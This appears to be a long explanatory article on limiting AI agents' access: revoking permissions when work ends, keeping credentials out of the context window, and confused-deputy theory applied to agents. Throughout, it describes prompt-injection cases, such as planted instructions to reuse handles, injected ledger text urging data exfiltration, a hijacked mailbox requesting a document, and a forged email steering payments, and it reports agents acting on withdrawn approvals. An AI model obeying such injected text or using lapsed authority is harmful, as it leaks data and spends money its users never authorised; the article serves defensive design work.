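Setting an expiry time on a permission means guessing how long the job will take. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) instead proposes ending access when the work that needed it ends. Its monitor, Portico, uses a written contract for the task to control which files and operations a coding agent can use at each step.

In the main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it over to a second. It starts with access to the first file, the related test and the command that runs the test. It then asks for the second file, which the contract allows, and Portico gives it handles for reading and writing that file. After the agent makes its changes and the tests pass, Portico invalidates the handles. The file's name is still in the context, but the agent can no longer open the file.

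Portico ends access only after a trusted event, such as when tests it ran itself pass or an authenticated person revokes access. Model output stating that the step is complete has no effect. Output stating that more work remains therefore cannot reopen access.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same access at the same points but never revoked it. Both completed all ten runs of one test and stayed within the contract. When the agent then tried to reuse the old access, Portico refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. That difference follows directly from the design. Their identical performance until then is the more useful finding, because a developer who measured only task success would not notice the leftover access.

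In six further cases, the model Qwen3-Coder 30B used a handle legitimately and then received a planted instruction to use it again. The cases covered writing files, changing the project's version history and contacting outside servers. The harmful action succeeded in all six cases without revocation and in none with Portico.

Ending access makes agents less likely to complete their tasks. On a set of 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents with full access succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 87% under Portico. Agents that could use only their initial permissions succeeded 21% of the time, so granting access on request recovered most of the loss. In further tests on real software projects, agents under Portico succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, compared with all 42 when access never ended. Some contracts ended access too early and offered no trusted way to renew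 it.

### Telling a model that access has ended

Someone could announce in the context that access has ended, rather than invalidate a handle. The agent then has to remember the announcement and work out its consequences. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) shows that this requires more than a list of who currently has access.

Suppose an organization lets Agent 1 export some data, and Agent 1 passes that permission to Agent 2. In a second case, the organization has also given Agent 2 permission directly. Both agents can export the data in either case. If the organization then revokes its grant to Agent 1, Agent 2 loses access in the first case but keeps it in the second. Before the revocation, a summary stating that both agents may export the data would be accurate in either case, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether Agent 2 would keep access afterward.

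The number of such differences grows quickly. Let *N* agents form a chain in which the organization gives access to the first agent and each agent passes it to the next. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, meaning direct grants that skip at least one agent. Adding a shortcut does not change who currently has access. But for each one, some later series of revocations makes an agent's access depend on that shortcut alone. An exact record must therefore distinguish at least

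2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

possible histories. For ten agents, this means recording 45 yes-or-no facts. A database can store them easily, but a summary written in prose could lose any of them.

Choi and colleagues tested this with pairs of histories that required opposite decisions after the same revocation. A pair counted as correct only if the model answered correctly for both histories. The models read announcements of grants, revocations and expiries in batches of eight and updated a memory of up to 1,024 tokens after each batch. The researchers then told them of one more revocation and asked whether a particular action was allowed.

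| Information available to the model | Qwen, correct pairs | Gemma, correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Its own memory | 57 of 96 | 61 of 96 |
| The full history | 90 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| An exact ledger of permissions | 94 of 96 | 88 of 96 |

The exact ledger always fitted within the memory limit, so lack of space does not explain the errors. Some memories kept a delegated permission but lost the earlier grant it depended on. In other cases the memory was good enough, but the model still answered incorrectly. Gemma's memories of expiry times passed all the researchers' checks in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

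Even a model that remembers a revocation has to learn of it in time. In another study, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, withdrew an approval or changed a condition behind it while an agent was working. The agent's instructions allowed the action only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how often the agent completed the task with an action that was no longer authorized:

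| Model | Without a notice | With a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| Gemma | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The totals for Fable are lower because they exclude runs that its provider's safety filter blocked. A clear and timely notice almost always worked for the three strongest models. But in 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, it had requested the final action together with the preparation for it, before any notice could arrive.

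Shutting off a forwarder works whether or not the agent notices or remembers anything. It also handles the case of the two agents correctly, because shutting off Agent 1's forwarder ends Agent 2's access only if Agent 2 has no forwarder directly from the organization. The connections between forwarders record which permission depends on which, so nobody has to reconstruct this from a history.

Any replacement for a forwarder must check permission at the moment of the action. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, software confirmed an approval shortly before changing a record, and the approval was withdrawn between the two steps. The change still went through unless the service that made it also checked the permission as part of the same operation.

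Choi and colleagues found a similar benefit from a gate that checked each proposed action against a trusted ledger. In 128 runs without the gate, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions, and all eight took effect. In a separate set of 128 runs with the gate, the model's judgement was no better and it again attempted eight, but the gate blocked them all.

A database can also store a revocation without enforcing it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five agent-memory systems that mark outdated facts as invalid instead of deleting them. None enforced the mark by default. Searches returned revoked policies, even ranking them above their replacements, and agents acted on the revoked policies. The researchers propose a guard that withholds revoked records from the agent.

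### Removing access in the middle of a task

Sometimes an agent should lose access before its task is finished. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock describes an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night. The agent needs to contact the processor to get the report, but after that it holds confidential data and should have no way to send it out.

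Someone writes a template for this job in advance. At the start of each run, software combines the template with the limits on the person and the agent service behind the run, and the result sets the most the agent may do for the next ten minutes. When the processor's report arrives, the harness holds it back from the model while a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet closes the connections to the processor and its support desk. The model receives the report only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change.

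One ledger entry contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, but the harness blocks the attempt because the agent can no longer send data that way. The agent can still post its result to the finance team, but only as status codes and totals in a fixed format with no free text.

The Trust Ratchet never restores access during a task, even if a person approves. Work that needs the lost access must start as a new task. The Trust Ratchet resembles Brauchler's proposal to remove tools when untrusted text arrives, except that confidential data triggers the loss of access.

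Silverlock gives no test results, and Cloudflare sells the kind of network and computing platform such a system would run on. The proposal also assumes that each task has one fixed set of permissions. Silverlock says nobody has yet built a complete, widely used solution for an agent that serves several people with different access.

### Turning a vague request into a grant

All these systems depend on a statement of what the task requires. This is simple for the quarterly reports, because summarizing a folder requires only permission to read it. If the manager asks the agent to "tidy up" the folder, deleting old drafts may be part of the job. The agent could then be unable to finish without permission to delete files. But that permission would also let it delete the reports if it followed the planted instruction.

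Using a model to interpret the request leads to both missing and unnecessary permissions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites one benchmark in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed while granting others that it did not, and another in which errors increased when requests were incomplete. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) concludes that making a model stricter or more lenient will not solve the problem, since the same model can make both mistakes on one task.

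Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, which uses a model to write its policies. With GPT-4o and no attacks, agents completed 78.4% of AgentDojo tasks under AgentCap and 68.0% under Progent. Progent's policies often limited arguments to values the model had predicted, which blocked legitimate calls that used other values.

A model can also misstate a clear rule. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model asked to write rules in a single step made errors in 62.5% of the rules for denying access. Some of the incorrect rules looked valid but contained no active prohibition. Models also turned permissions for one person, such as "the assigned nurse", into permissions for every nurse.

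An attacker can also try to influence how a task is translated into permissions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) examines a system in which a model predicts the necessary permissions from a task description. If an attacker alters the description, the model will grant too many permissions. The system therefore applies a fixed cap on each department's permissions and prohibits dangerous combinations. These rules limit the damage, but an attacker may still obtain any permission the rules allow.

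Training can reduce how much unnecessary access a model tries to use. Tu and Tu trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks with penalties for using more authority than necessary. On 500 other tasks, the share it completed safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. That result came from the best of three training runs, and on a smaller test the other two reached only about 86%. Tu and Tu also supplied the correct limits for every task. They recommend the training as an addition to permission checks.

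People also make mistakes when they write grants. AgentCap's analysis tool found that one of AgentCap's own policies made the tool for deleting customers unusable, because a required permission was also on the list of forbidden combinations. Portico likewise enforces its contract as written. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately added the wrong file to a contract, Portico let the agent open it.

The remaining option is to ask the user. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAuth, which opens a permission dialog when a request is too vague to justify a call. To test it, the researchers had to rewrite some of AgentDojo's tasks more precisely. Asking would settle whether "tidy up" includes deletion, but frequent questions bring back approval fatigue. Tu and Tu note that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of its permission prompts. Silverlock would therefore have people approve a template once for each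 kind of task. That works better for a nightly comparison of ledgers than for a request the manager has never made.

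## Keys in the text and references kept outside it

Even a permission that lasts only five minutes can leak through anything the model writes if it is stored as a secret string in the context window. A harness can instead keep the permission and give the model only a name for it. The Endo Familiar, a prototype user interface for granting access to programs, takes this approach with AI agents. An agent starts without its user's account and receives references to particular objects as it needs them.

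### Access that travels as data

A password, a bearer token or a secret link (a web address that opens a document for anyone who has it) works like a house key, because whoever has a copy can use it and give copies to anyone. Miller and colleagues call this model *capabilities as keys* and contrast it with object capabilities, which a program can pass only to programs it can already reach.

Boebert's 1984 argument, which Miller and colleagues retell, shows what can go wrong when programs can store and read access rights as data. Of two programs, Alice and Bob, only Bob is cleared to read secret files. Bob may also read Alice's file but not write to it, so Bob cannot leak secrets to Alice. Alice then stores its write capability for that file in the file itself. Bob reads the file, obtains the capability, and can now copy secrets to where Alice can read them.

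Boebert concluded that capability systems could not enforce such clearances. Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data. In most capability systems, Bob's permission to read Alice's file would cover only the data in it.

A context window has no such separation. Suppose a web-browsing agent shares a memory with a payroll agent that has no login for sending files out. If the browsing agent saves a note containing the key to an upload service, the payroll agent gets the key by reading the note. It can then send out the payroll data with any tool that can contact the service.

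Signing a key does not restore the separation. In *Comparing capability systems*, Karp (2026) asked a capability mailing list for the pros and cons of different designs. Pierre Thierry replied that capabilities "made of bits" lose *confinement*, the guarantee that a program cannot pass its access to outsiders. Karp added that certificates have the same problem, because a holder can share the certificate along with its secret key. Adding restrictions to a macaroon before passing it on limits what a leaked copy can do, but the macaroon is still a string that a model could repeat.

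### How keys reach the context

A model can read a password or key that nobody pasted into the chat. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes an agent that listed a computer's running programs while debugging. One program's command line included an API key, a string that gives access to an online service. The key entered the transcript with the rest of the output and stayed there on later turns.

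In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such leaks in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people add to agents. They examined 17,022 skills from one marketplace and found credential leaks in 520, or 3.1%. Debugging output accounted for 73.5% of the issues they classed as vulnerabilities. The values programmers print while testing used to go to a screen or a log file, but agent harnesses add them to the context window.

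That percentage is a share of the problems found, and few skills have the problem. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) searched a different registry and flagged 2,511 skills, about 5% of the total, as possibly printing a credential. Closer checks confirmed 22 leaks, and a sample of the unclear cases suggested about 125 more, for a total of about 0.3% of the registry. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues ran the skills, and doing so can also reveal secrets that appear only at run time.

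Once a secret is in the context, a prompt injection may be able to extract it. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) placed sensitive data in the context of an agent built on a small model and had it summarize malicious web pages. The agent sent the data to an outside server in about 89% of 480 runs. A stronger model would probably leak the data less often, but the data's security would still depend on the model's behavior.

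### What the Familiar's agent holds

Endo is an open-source framework for running JavaScript programs that do not trust one another. Its daemon, a program that stays running on the user's computer, hosts guest programs in separate processes. In *Create Endo AI Agent Capp*, the developer kriskowal planned an AI agent as one of these guests. The agent starts with a place to store names, a mailbox, one process for running code, and the ability to request references or ask for code to be run. It has to request the connection and credential for its own language model.

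In Endo, people and agents refer to objects by *pet names*, names that have meaning only in their owner's directory. The word "budget" might refer to a document in the office manager's directory and to nothing in the agent's. The *Endo Daemon Skill*, a file of commands for working with Endo's agents, has one command for listing the user's names and another for listing an agent's.

Suppose the manager asks the agent to summarize the March budget. The agent has no reference to it and has to ask for one. In the design Endo describes for the daemon, guests make requests through a public interface and the user answers through a private one. An injected sentence could therefore influence what the agent requests, but it could not supply the answer. The manager responds with a read-only reference to the budget, and the agent saves it as "budget".

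The model then writes code to read the document. Under kriskowal's plan, the agent turns this code into a request that the user sees before the code runs. The code can reach only the objects it is given. In ordinary JavaScript, a program can contact a website through a built-in function called `fetch`. If Endo does not supply `fetch` or something equivalent, the budget code cannot contact a website, whatever the model wrote. A shell command, by contrast, can normally reach everything the user's account can.

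In Endo, writing a reference's name also doesn't send the reference. If the agent puts the word "budget" in an ordinary email, the recipient gets only the word. To share access, the agent has to send the reference itself through Endo. Inside one process, JavaScript prevents a program from obtaining a reference by guessing its address. Between computers, Endo represents references as large random numbers sent over encrypted connections. If a tool printed one of these numbers where a model could read it, the number could leak as a password does, so the software has to keep these numbers out of the text the model reads.

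Code confinement is the best-tested part of this. According to Endo, Agoric and MetaMask, two companies that make blockchain software, already rely on its hardened form of JavaScript to isolate other people's code. The Familiar is less mature. Mark Miller described it as "in progress" in the March 2026 discussion that Karp started, and kriskowal's plan for the agent has nothing under its security and testing headings. The prototype has not yet shown that people can judge the requests they receive, and an office manager who has to approve JavaScript may do so without reading it.

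### A secret link and "document 1"

A harness can use names in much the same way without adopting Endo. Suppose the manager wants an agent to check the March budget and email a colleague the total. The manager could paste in a secret link that allows editing. Alternatively, the manager could select the budget in a file picker, and the harness would add a line to a table that belongs to this session:

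"document 1" → March budget, read only.

The model outputs a request to read "document 1". The harness looks up the name, finds that it refers to the budget, fetches the budget with a credential that the model never receives, and returns the text.

Later, the manager attaches the full log of the session to a public support request. What a stranger can do with it depends on which method the manager chose:

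| A stranger with the log can | Secret link | "document 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Read the parts of the budget the agent opened | Yes | Yes |
| Open the rest of the budget, or next week's version | Yes, until someone disables the link | No |
| Change the figures | Yes, until someone disables the link | No |

The handle protects access to the document but not text that the agent has already read. If the manager used a link, the remedy is to disable it, which would also cut off any colleagues who use it. The handle doesn't need to be disabled, because "document 1" doesn't refer to anything outside the session.

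During the session, however, the handle gives much less protection. Suppose an attacker has hijacked the colleague's mailbox and replies asking the agent to send document 1 to an outside address. If the model complies, it calls the email tool with "document 1" as the attachment, and the harness fetches and attaches the budget. The attacker receives the document without having the link. The "read only" entry does not stop this, because sending a copy requires only permission to read. To prevent this, the harness would need a further rule about where the document may go.

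### Whether a guessable name can be a capability

A capability is supposed to be unforgeable, but anyone can type "document 1". Unix has a similar arrangement. When the shell opens a file for a program such as cat, the program refers to the open file by a small number called a *file descriptor*. Any program can produce the number 3, but the operating system looks it up in that program's own table, so a guess can reach only files the program already has open. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors nearly equivalent to object capabilities. They have a reservation about how programs pass descriptors to one another, but they do not object that the numbers are easy to guess.

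By that standard, the capability is the entry in the harness's table, and "document 1" is an index to it. The session as a whole cannot name a document outside its table, so it has the property Miller and colleagues call "no designation without authority".

The individual sources of text in the session do not. Suppose the table also contains "document 2", a list of salaries that the manager selected for another part of the job. A stranger's email can name document 2, or just mention "the other file", and the session supplies the authority to open it. The handle is useless to an outsider with a copy of the log, but for a stranger whose message is in the context, it works as (SYSX)BILL did at Tymshare, although the authority behind it now covers two documents instead of a whole account.

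Replacing "document 2" with a long random string would not fix this, because the model can read the string and repeat it. Unguessable handles help when several sessions or agents share one store, because a guess might reach somebody else's data. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) uses them for this reason and records with each handle who may use it, in which session, until when, and at which destinations the harness may reveal the data behind it. "Document 1" had no rule limiting destinations.

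### Credentials the model never reads

A model never has to read a password, unlike a budget it is asked to summarize. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare company's agents, each with a separate program beside it that holds all the keys. The agent sends its requests to this program, which adds the right key and forwards them. An attacker who takes over the agent can still make requests through the program, within its limits on destinations, frequency and size, but cannot steal the keys.

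Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a similar product made by their own company, Corvic. The agent's code names a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and software outside the code's reach attaches the credential to requests for that site. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code held no credential. No credential appeared in replies from three websites that repeat back whatever they receive. All 16 checks gave the expected result, but the researchers did not test what happens when an approved site redirects a request elsewhere.

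Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that keeping credentials outside the text leaves some problems unsolved. On their own 25-point risk scale, it lowered the risk of a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the risk of a connector with too much power only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the reasoning is sound, because an agent that can use a key to delete a repository can do so without ever reading the key.

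Another approach, described in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), uses a broker to tie each token to the identity of the agent that receives it, so a copy does not work under any other identity. This removes the main danger of a bearer token in a log, but an attacker who controls the agent can still use whatever access the token gives.

Secrets that turn up unexpectedly in tool output are harder to keep out, because software has to recognize them first. Xia and Park's SlotGuard replaces each one it finds with a fake of the same format before the text goes to the model's provider. When the model uses the fake in a command, the harness substitutes the real value. The format matters because a label such as "API_KEY" can lead a model to treat the key as missing. On 200 tasks, in which SlotGuard also disguised private file paths, four models succeeded between 89.5% and 100% of the time, compared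 with 2.5% when generic labels replaced the sensitive text. None of 852 planted credentials leaked to the provider, while the strongest alternative leaked 23.5%.

Xia and Park designed SlotGuard against a provider that keeps what it receives, not against an attacker who steers the agent. Protection against such an attacker depends on which requests the harness puts the real key into. If it did so in any outgoing request, an injected instruction could have the model send the fake key to an attacker's server, and the harness would replace it with the real one. Corvic's software avoids this by attaching a credential only to requests for the site it belongs to.

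SecureClaw extends the idea from passwords to documents, somewhat as CaMeL's variables do. When an agent reads an invoice, a gateway stores the original and returns a handle with a short summary, such as the vendor, amount and due date. The agent can then propose sending the invoice to an approver. A policy engine approves that exact request, and a separate program checks the approval before retrieving and sending the invoice. If the agent changes the recipient after the approval, the check fails.

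Ma and Schmid tested this with gpt-4o-mini on AgentLeak, a benchmark for leaks in multi-agent systems. Private data leaked in 94% of 496 attacked scenarios without a defence and in 3.2% with SecureClaw. In a smaller test with 24 attacks, they kept the check on outgoing actions but let the agents read the original data. Data then leaked through messages between agents in five cases, because the check came too late to stop one agent from passing a secret to another. No data leaked this way when they kept the handles and removed the check.

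On AgentDojo, 4 of 629 attacks succeeded against SecureClaw, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 70% to 61%. Three of the four successful attacks directed a permitted kind of action at a party the attacker chose, and the fourth made a permitted change to the wrong object. None of them broke a handle or forged an approval.

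## What capabilities cannot prevent

In the attacks that got past SecureClaw, the agent used permissions it properly held, and the attacker influenced how it used them. Capabilities stop only some attacks of this kind, known as confused deputy attacks, as Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks* (2016). They also worked out what it would take to stop the rest. Capabilities nonetheless have a reputation for preventing these attacks, and lecture slides from Pomona College list "Eliminates confused deputy problems" among their advantages.

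### A language with two sets of rules

The proof uses a simple programming language. A program is a series of commands, each running at some rank of authority. Every memory location has an owner, which also has a rank, and a command may write to a location only if the command ranks at least as high as the owner. The proof allows many ranks, but two are enough here. The attacker has the low rank, and the deputy and everything worth protecting have the high one. A program needs one reference to read a location and another to write to it.

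Rajani and colleagues give this language two sets of rules. Under the access control rules, the system checks a command's rank when the command writes. Under the capability rules, the system checks every value a command computes and halts the program if the value is a write reference that the command ranks too low to use. A low-ranked command therefore cannot even hold a write reference to a protected location, which is how Rajani and colleagues model the property "no designation without authority".

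Both sets of rules stop a low command from writing directly to a protected location. Under access control, however, an attacker who cannot use a reference to the billing file can still store that reference where the deputy will pick it up. The capability rules prevent this by halting the program as soon as the attacker's code produces the reference.

To compare the two, the researchers needed a definition of a program that is free from confused deputy attacks, and they believe theirs is the first formal one. Take a program with a gap in it, and let the attacker fill the gap with any code that runs at low rank. Then list the locations the attacker would like to change. The program is free from attacks if, whatever code the attacker inserts, at least one of these conditions holds for each location on the list:

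1. The location ends with the same value that any other code in the gap would have produced.
2. The attacker's code could have written that final value there alone, without the deputy.

The attacker cannot influence the location if the first condition holds, and does not need a deputy if the second does.

The first example is a simplified version of Hardy's compiler. The user stores a source program in one location and a write reference to the output file in another. The compiler, running at high rank, writes its output to the file that the reference points to. Under access control, an attacker can store a write reference to a protected file. The file's final contents then depend on the attacker's source program, and the attacker could not have written them alone, so both conditions fail. Under the capability rules, an attacker can store only references they could have used directly, so the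 second condition holds and the attack is no longer possible.

### Handing over a reference, or only a value

In the compiler attack, the deputy receives the write reference from the attacker. Rajani and colleagues call this *explicit designation*. In *implicit designation*, the deputy already has the reference, and the attacker influences what the deputy writes with it. Capabilities do not prevent attacks of this kind, and one of the counterexamples takes only two lines:

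```
low:   the attacker's code, which can set "answer" to true or false
high:  if answer then protected := 41 else protected := 42
```

The attacker's code writes only to a location it may write to, so the capability rules give no reason to halt it. The deputy uses a reference it is entitled to use. Yet the attacker can choose whether the protected location ends up holding 41 or 42. If the location held some other number at the start, the attacker could not have produced either result without the deputy, so both conditions fail.

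Another counterexample has no branch. The deputy copies a value from a location the attacker controls into a protected one, as a web server might pass a visitor's text into a database the visitor cannot reach. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection.

An attacker can also exploit a write reference to a protected location if a low-ranked location already contains that reference when the program starts. The attacker cannot take the reference out and use it, because the rules would halt the program. But the deputy can follow it and may write the attacker's chosen value to the protected location.

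### What it takes to stop every attack

Capabilities do suffice under two restrictions: neither the deputy's code nor the initial memory may contain write references to the protected locations the attacker targets. The deputy could then get such a reference only from the attacker, and the capability rules prevent that.

A deputy restricted in this way cannot write to any of those locations, but Tymshare's compiler needed to write its statistics file, and a payment agent needs to move money. Rajani and colleagues concede that the restrictions "render the language useless for almost all practical purposes".

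Their alternative is to go back to the access control rules and add *provenance tracking*. The system labels each computed value with the lowest rank among the locations the program read to compute it. Before the program writes to a protected location, the system checks the labels on the value and the reference, and halts the program if either is too low.

The lower-overhead version, *explicit* tracking, follows values as the program reads and copies them, but it ignores branches. It stops the database attack but misses the choice between 41 and 42, because both numbers come from the deputy's own code. *Full* tracking also labels the program's current position. The system lowers this label when the program enters a branch that depends on low-ranked data and restores it when the branch ends. Rajani and colleagues prove that full tracking prevents every confused deputy attack in their language,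 with no restrictions on the deputy's code or the memory.

The cost is that tracking also halts harmless programs:

| Program | Can an attacker exploit it? | Capabilities | Explicit tracking | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes to a file the attacker designates | Yes | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Copies the attacker's value to a protected location | Yes | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
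| Lets the attacker's true or false decide the value | Yes | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Copies a lower-ranked value, with no attacker present | No | Runs | Halted | Halted |
| Branches on a lower-ranked value, with no attacker present | No | Runs | Runs | Halted |

Miller warned of the same loss in the discussion of CaMeL that Karp started, and saw one way to reduce it: training whoever writes the code, human or model, to write code that the checker accepts.

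The definition is so strict that it counts even influences the deputy's owner wants. In a fuller version of the compiler example, the compiler also writes the bill, and a longer source program may properly lead to a bigger bill. Rajani and colleagues therefore let the programmer mark part of a program as *endorsed*, meaning that the deputy intentionally acts on the other party's input there. The definition excludes endorsed parts, and the tracking rules skip their label check there. Someone still has to judge which parts to endorse, and the theorem provides no method for doing so.

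### The landlord and the electricity company

Suppose a tenant gives an agent two capabilities, one to pay the landlord and one to pay the electricity company. Neither can send money anywhere else. The tenant writes, "There's an email about an overdue bill. Please pay it." The electricity bill is due, but a stranger has sent an email claiming that the rent is late, and the agent pays the landlord.

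The stranger had no capability to pay anyone and passed none to the agent. The agent chose which of its own capabilities to use based on the one fact the email supplied. The email did not need to include an account number.

This applies the idea of the theorem and not the theorem itself, which covers programs in one small language and says nothing about language models. It also varies the published examples, in which the attacker changes what the deputy writes to a location. Here the attacker changes which location the deputy writes to. But a conventional program that makes the same choice does fit the language:

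```
low:   the stranger's email, which sets "about_rent" to true or false
high:  if about_rent then landlord := 900 else electricity := 120
```

If both locations start at zero, the email determines whether the landlord's location ends at 900, a value the stranger could not have written there alone. This meets Rajani and colleagues' definition of a confused deputy attack, and both the capability rules and explicit tracking allow it. Full tracking halts the program before either payment, but it would also do so for an email from an honest sender.

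The capabilities still limit the harm to the tenant. With an ordinary payment tool, the stranger could have named any account and taken the money. Here the worst outcome is that the landlord gets 900 too early and the electricity bill goes unpaid. A limit of one rent payment a month would reduce the harm further. The landlord may have the most to gain from this attack, and already has the tenant's email address.

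Web browsers work similarly. Jagadeesan, Pitcher and Riely (2012) treat the browser as a deputy that attaches the user's cookies to requests according to the addresses it finds in web pages, which makes cross-site request forgery possible. Because a capability gives access without further checks, they conclude that software has to constrain who holds one. They also ask whether a deputy should be free to add its own capabilities to any request that someone else initiates. The tenant's agent does this whenever an email prompts it to make a payment.

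### The capability community's reply

In *Confused deputy*, a thread on the friam and cap-talk mailing lists, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved that a capability system cannot express a confused deputy vulnerability. William ML Leslie replied that it can, because a deputy can store its capabilities in a table and let the client choose one by name. If the deputy instead uses a capability that the client provided, Leslie wrote, the client must already have authority over the resource. Capability systems therefore allow programmers to build a deputy that nobody can confuse, but do not require them to.

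Karp asked for a formal proof of that last point. Mark Miller pointed to two doctoral theses and to an argument in *Capability Myths Demolished*, which Miller called precise but not formal. Miller summarized the argument loosely: a deputy is not vulnerable if it uses only object capabilities to designate resources. Miller called this a severe restriction that many normal deputies do not meet. Most of those deputies are still safe, Miller added, but this argument cannot prove it. Karp replied that section 8.1 of Fred Spiessens's thesis was the kind of proof Karp had been looking for.

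Miller and Leslie do not contradict Rajani and colleagues on the central point. Leslie's map is another form of the tenant's agent, in which the payees are the entries and the email determines which one is chosen. Miller's condition and the 2016 restrictions have a similar effect, since both keep a deputy from using its own access on a resource that someone else chose. Karp later started a cap-talk thread on the 2016 paper. The thread had 26 messages by October 6, 2026.

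There is more disagreement about what counts as an attack. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a thread that Miller (2026) started, Karp defined a confused deputy as one that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." The program that writes 41 or 42 would not qualify, since it writes to the same location either way and the attacker designates nothing. Charlie Landau made a similar argument about another case in *Is this a confused deputy?* (2025), suggesting that Alice really has a set of files "which contain whatever Bob says should go there".

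On that view, two of the three published counterexamples look more like bad design than confusion. The tenant's agent is harder to dismiss as bad design, because the email determines which payee the agent pays. That case meets Karp's definition as well as the formal one.

The claim that most ordinary deputies are safe rests on Miller's experience, and Miller gave no figures. Miller's rule of thumb is that a deputy is probably safe if it does no *rights amplification*, which means combining two capabilities to gain access that neither gives alone. Karp, in *Group delegation* (2026), prefers the name "rights combination". For example, a client might hand over a locked box that it cannot open, and the deputy might open it with its own key. The client has then designated something it had no access to. Most programs never do this, so they are probably safe by Miller's rule.

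That reasoning is plausible for conventional software, where a programmer decides which input can reach which reference, but it does not apply as easily to agents. A model designates almost everything with strings, such as a file path, a payee's name or "document 1", and the harness turns each string into access. An agent with a table of capabilities therefore closely resembles Leslie's map on every tool call.

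Replacing all those strings with capabilities is hard even for specialists. In *String processing errors* (2026), Karp considered someone who wants to delegate access to everything in a large folder. Giving each entry its own capability would require an enormous number of them, and they would not cover entries added later. Karp had hoped for a way to select an entry without a string. In August, in *Designating the resource with certificate capabilities* (2026), Karp had no problem with systems that designate a resource with the certificate that grants access to it, or with a code computed from that certificate. Karp was concerned about systems in which the requester writes out the resource's name.

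In the March thread, Matt Rice described the capability remedy as stopping deputies from using authority on behalf of others, so that users have to supply their own. The tenant could do this by attaching only the electricity capability to the request. The stranger's email could then no longer make the agent send money to the landlord. But the tenant would first have to open the email to find out which bill it concerned, which was part of the agent's job.

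### One model reads everything

Anyone who reads the two-line payment program can find the branch and the input that controls it, but a language model has no equivalent line of code. Because of this difference, David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, as Hardy's remedy repairs the compiler, but with a model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack.

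David C measures the impact of an attack as the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. By that measure capabilities are well worth having, because they reduce what the stranger can reach from the tenant's whole bank account to two payees. They do little to reduce the likelihood of an attack. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may reveal them.

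The word "inherently" overstates the evidence. David C writes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, which is a forecast rather than a proof. Models have become much better at resisting familiar attacks, as GPT-5.5's results on AgentDojo suggest. But a low failure rate on known attacks does not guarantee that new ones will fail, and David C notes that attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways to get past a filter.

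Full provenance tracking runs into the same difficulty. In the small language, the system restores the program's label when a branch ends. But an email that enters a model's context in the morning can influence every later token until the harness removes it, so a cautious label would stay low all day and block nearly every payment. CaMeL avoids this by keeping such text away from the model that plans.

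Surapani and colleagues argue that an authorizer needs two graphs for each tool call. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. If an email prompts an agent to pay the landlord, the delegation graph shows whether the agent may make the payment, and the provenance graph helps establish whether the email came from someone entitled to request it. A mailbox belongs in both graphs because it needs protection and is also a source of text from strangers. Capabilities can represent the delegation graph very well, but they don't record which text led the model to use them.

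### Details that users want documents to supply

If the tenant had written "pay whichever bill the email is about", the stranger's influence would have been part of the request. In the terms of Rajani and colleagues, the tenant would have endorsed that influence, so the payment would not count as a confused deputy attack. Endorsement changes who is responsible for the decision, but the forged email would do just as much harm, because the landlord would still get 900 that was not due.

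The compiler example suggests how to endorse an influence safely. The user can affect the bill only through a function that computes a charge from the source program, so they cannot write an arbitrary amount. The tenant's agent could have similar limits. For instance, an email might determine which of the two payees the agent pays, while the harness blocks a second rent payment in the same month. Somebody who knows what a normal bill looks like has to set these limits.

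Because users often want an agent to follow or repeat a document, software cannot treat the document's influence as a sign of attack. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested DonkeyRail, a guardrail that raises an alert if an agent's reply is worded too similarly to the documents the agent retrieved. It is meant to catch injected instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next.

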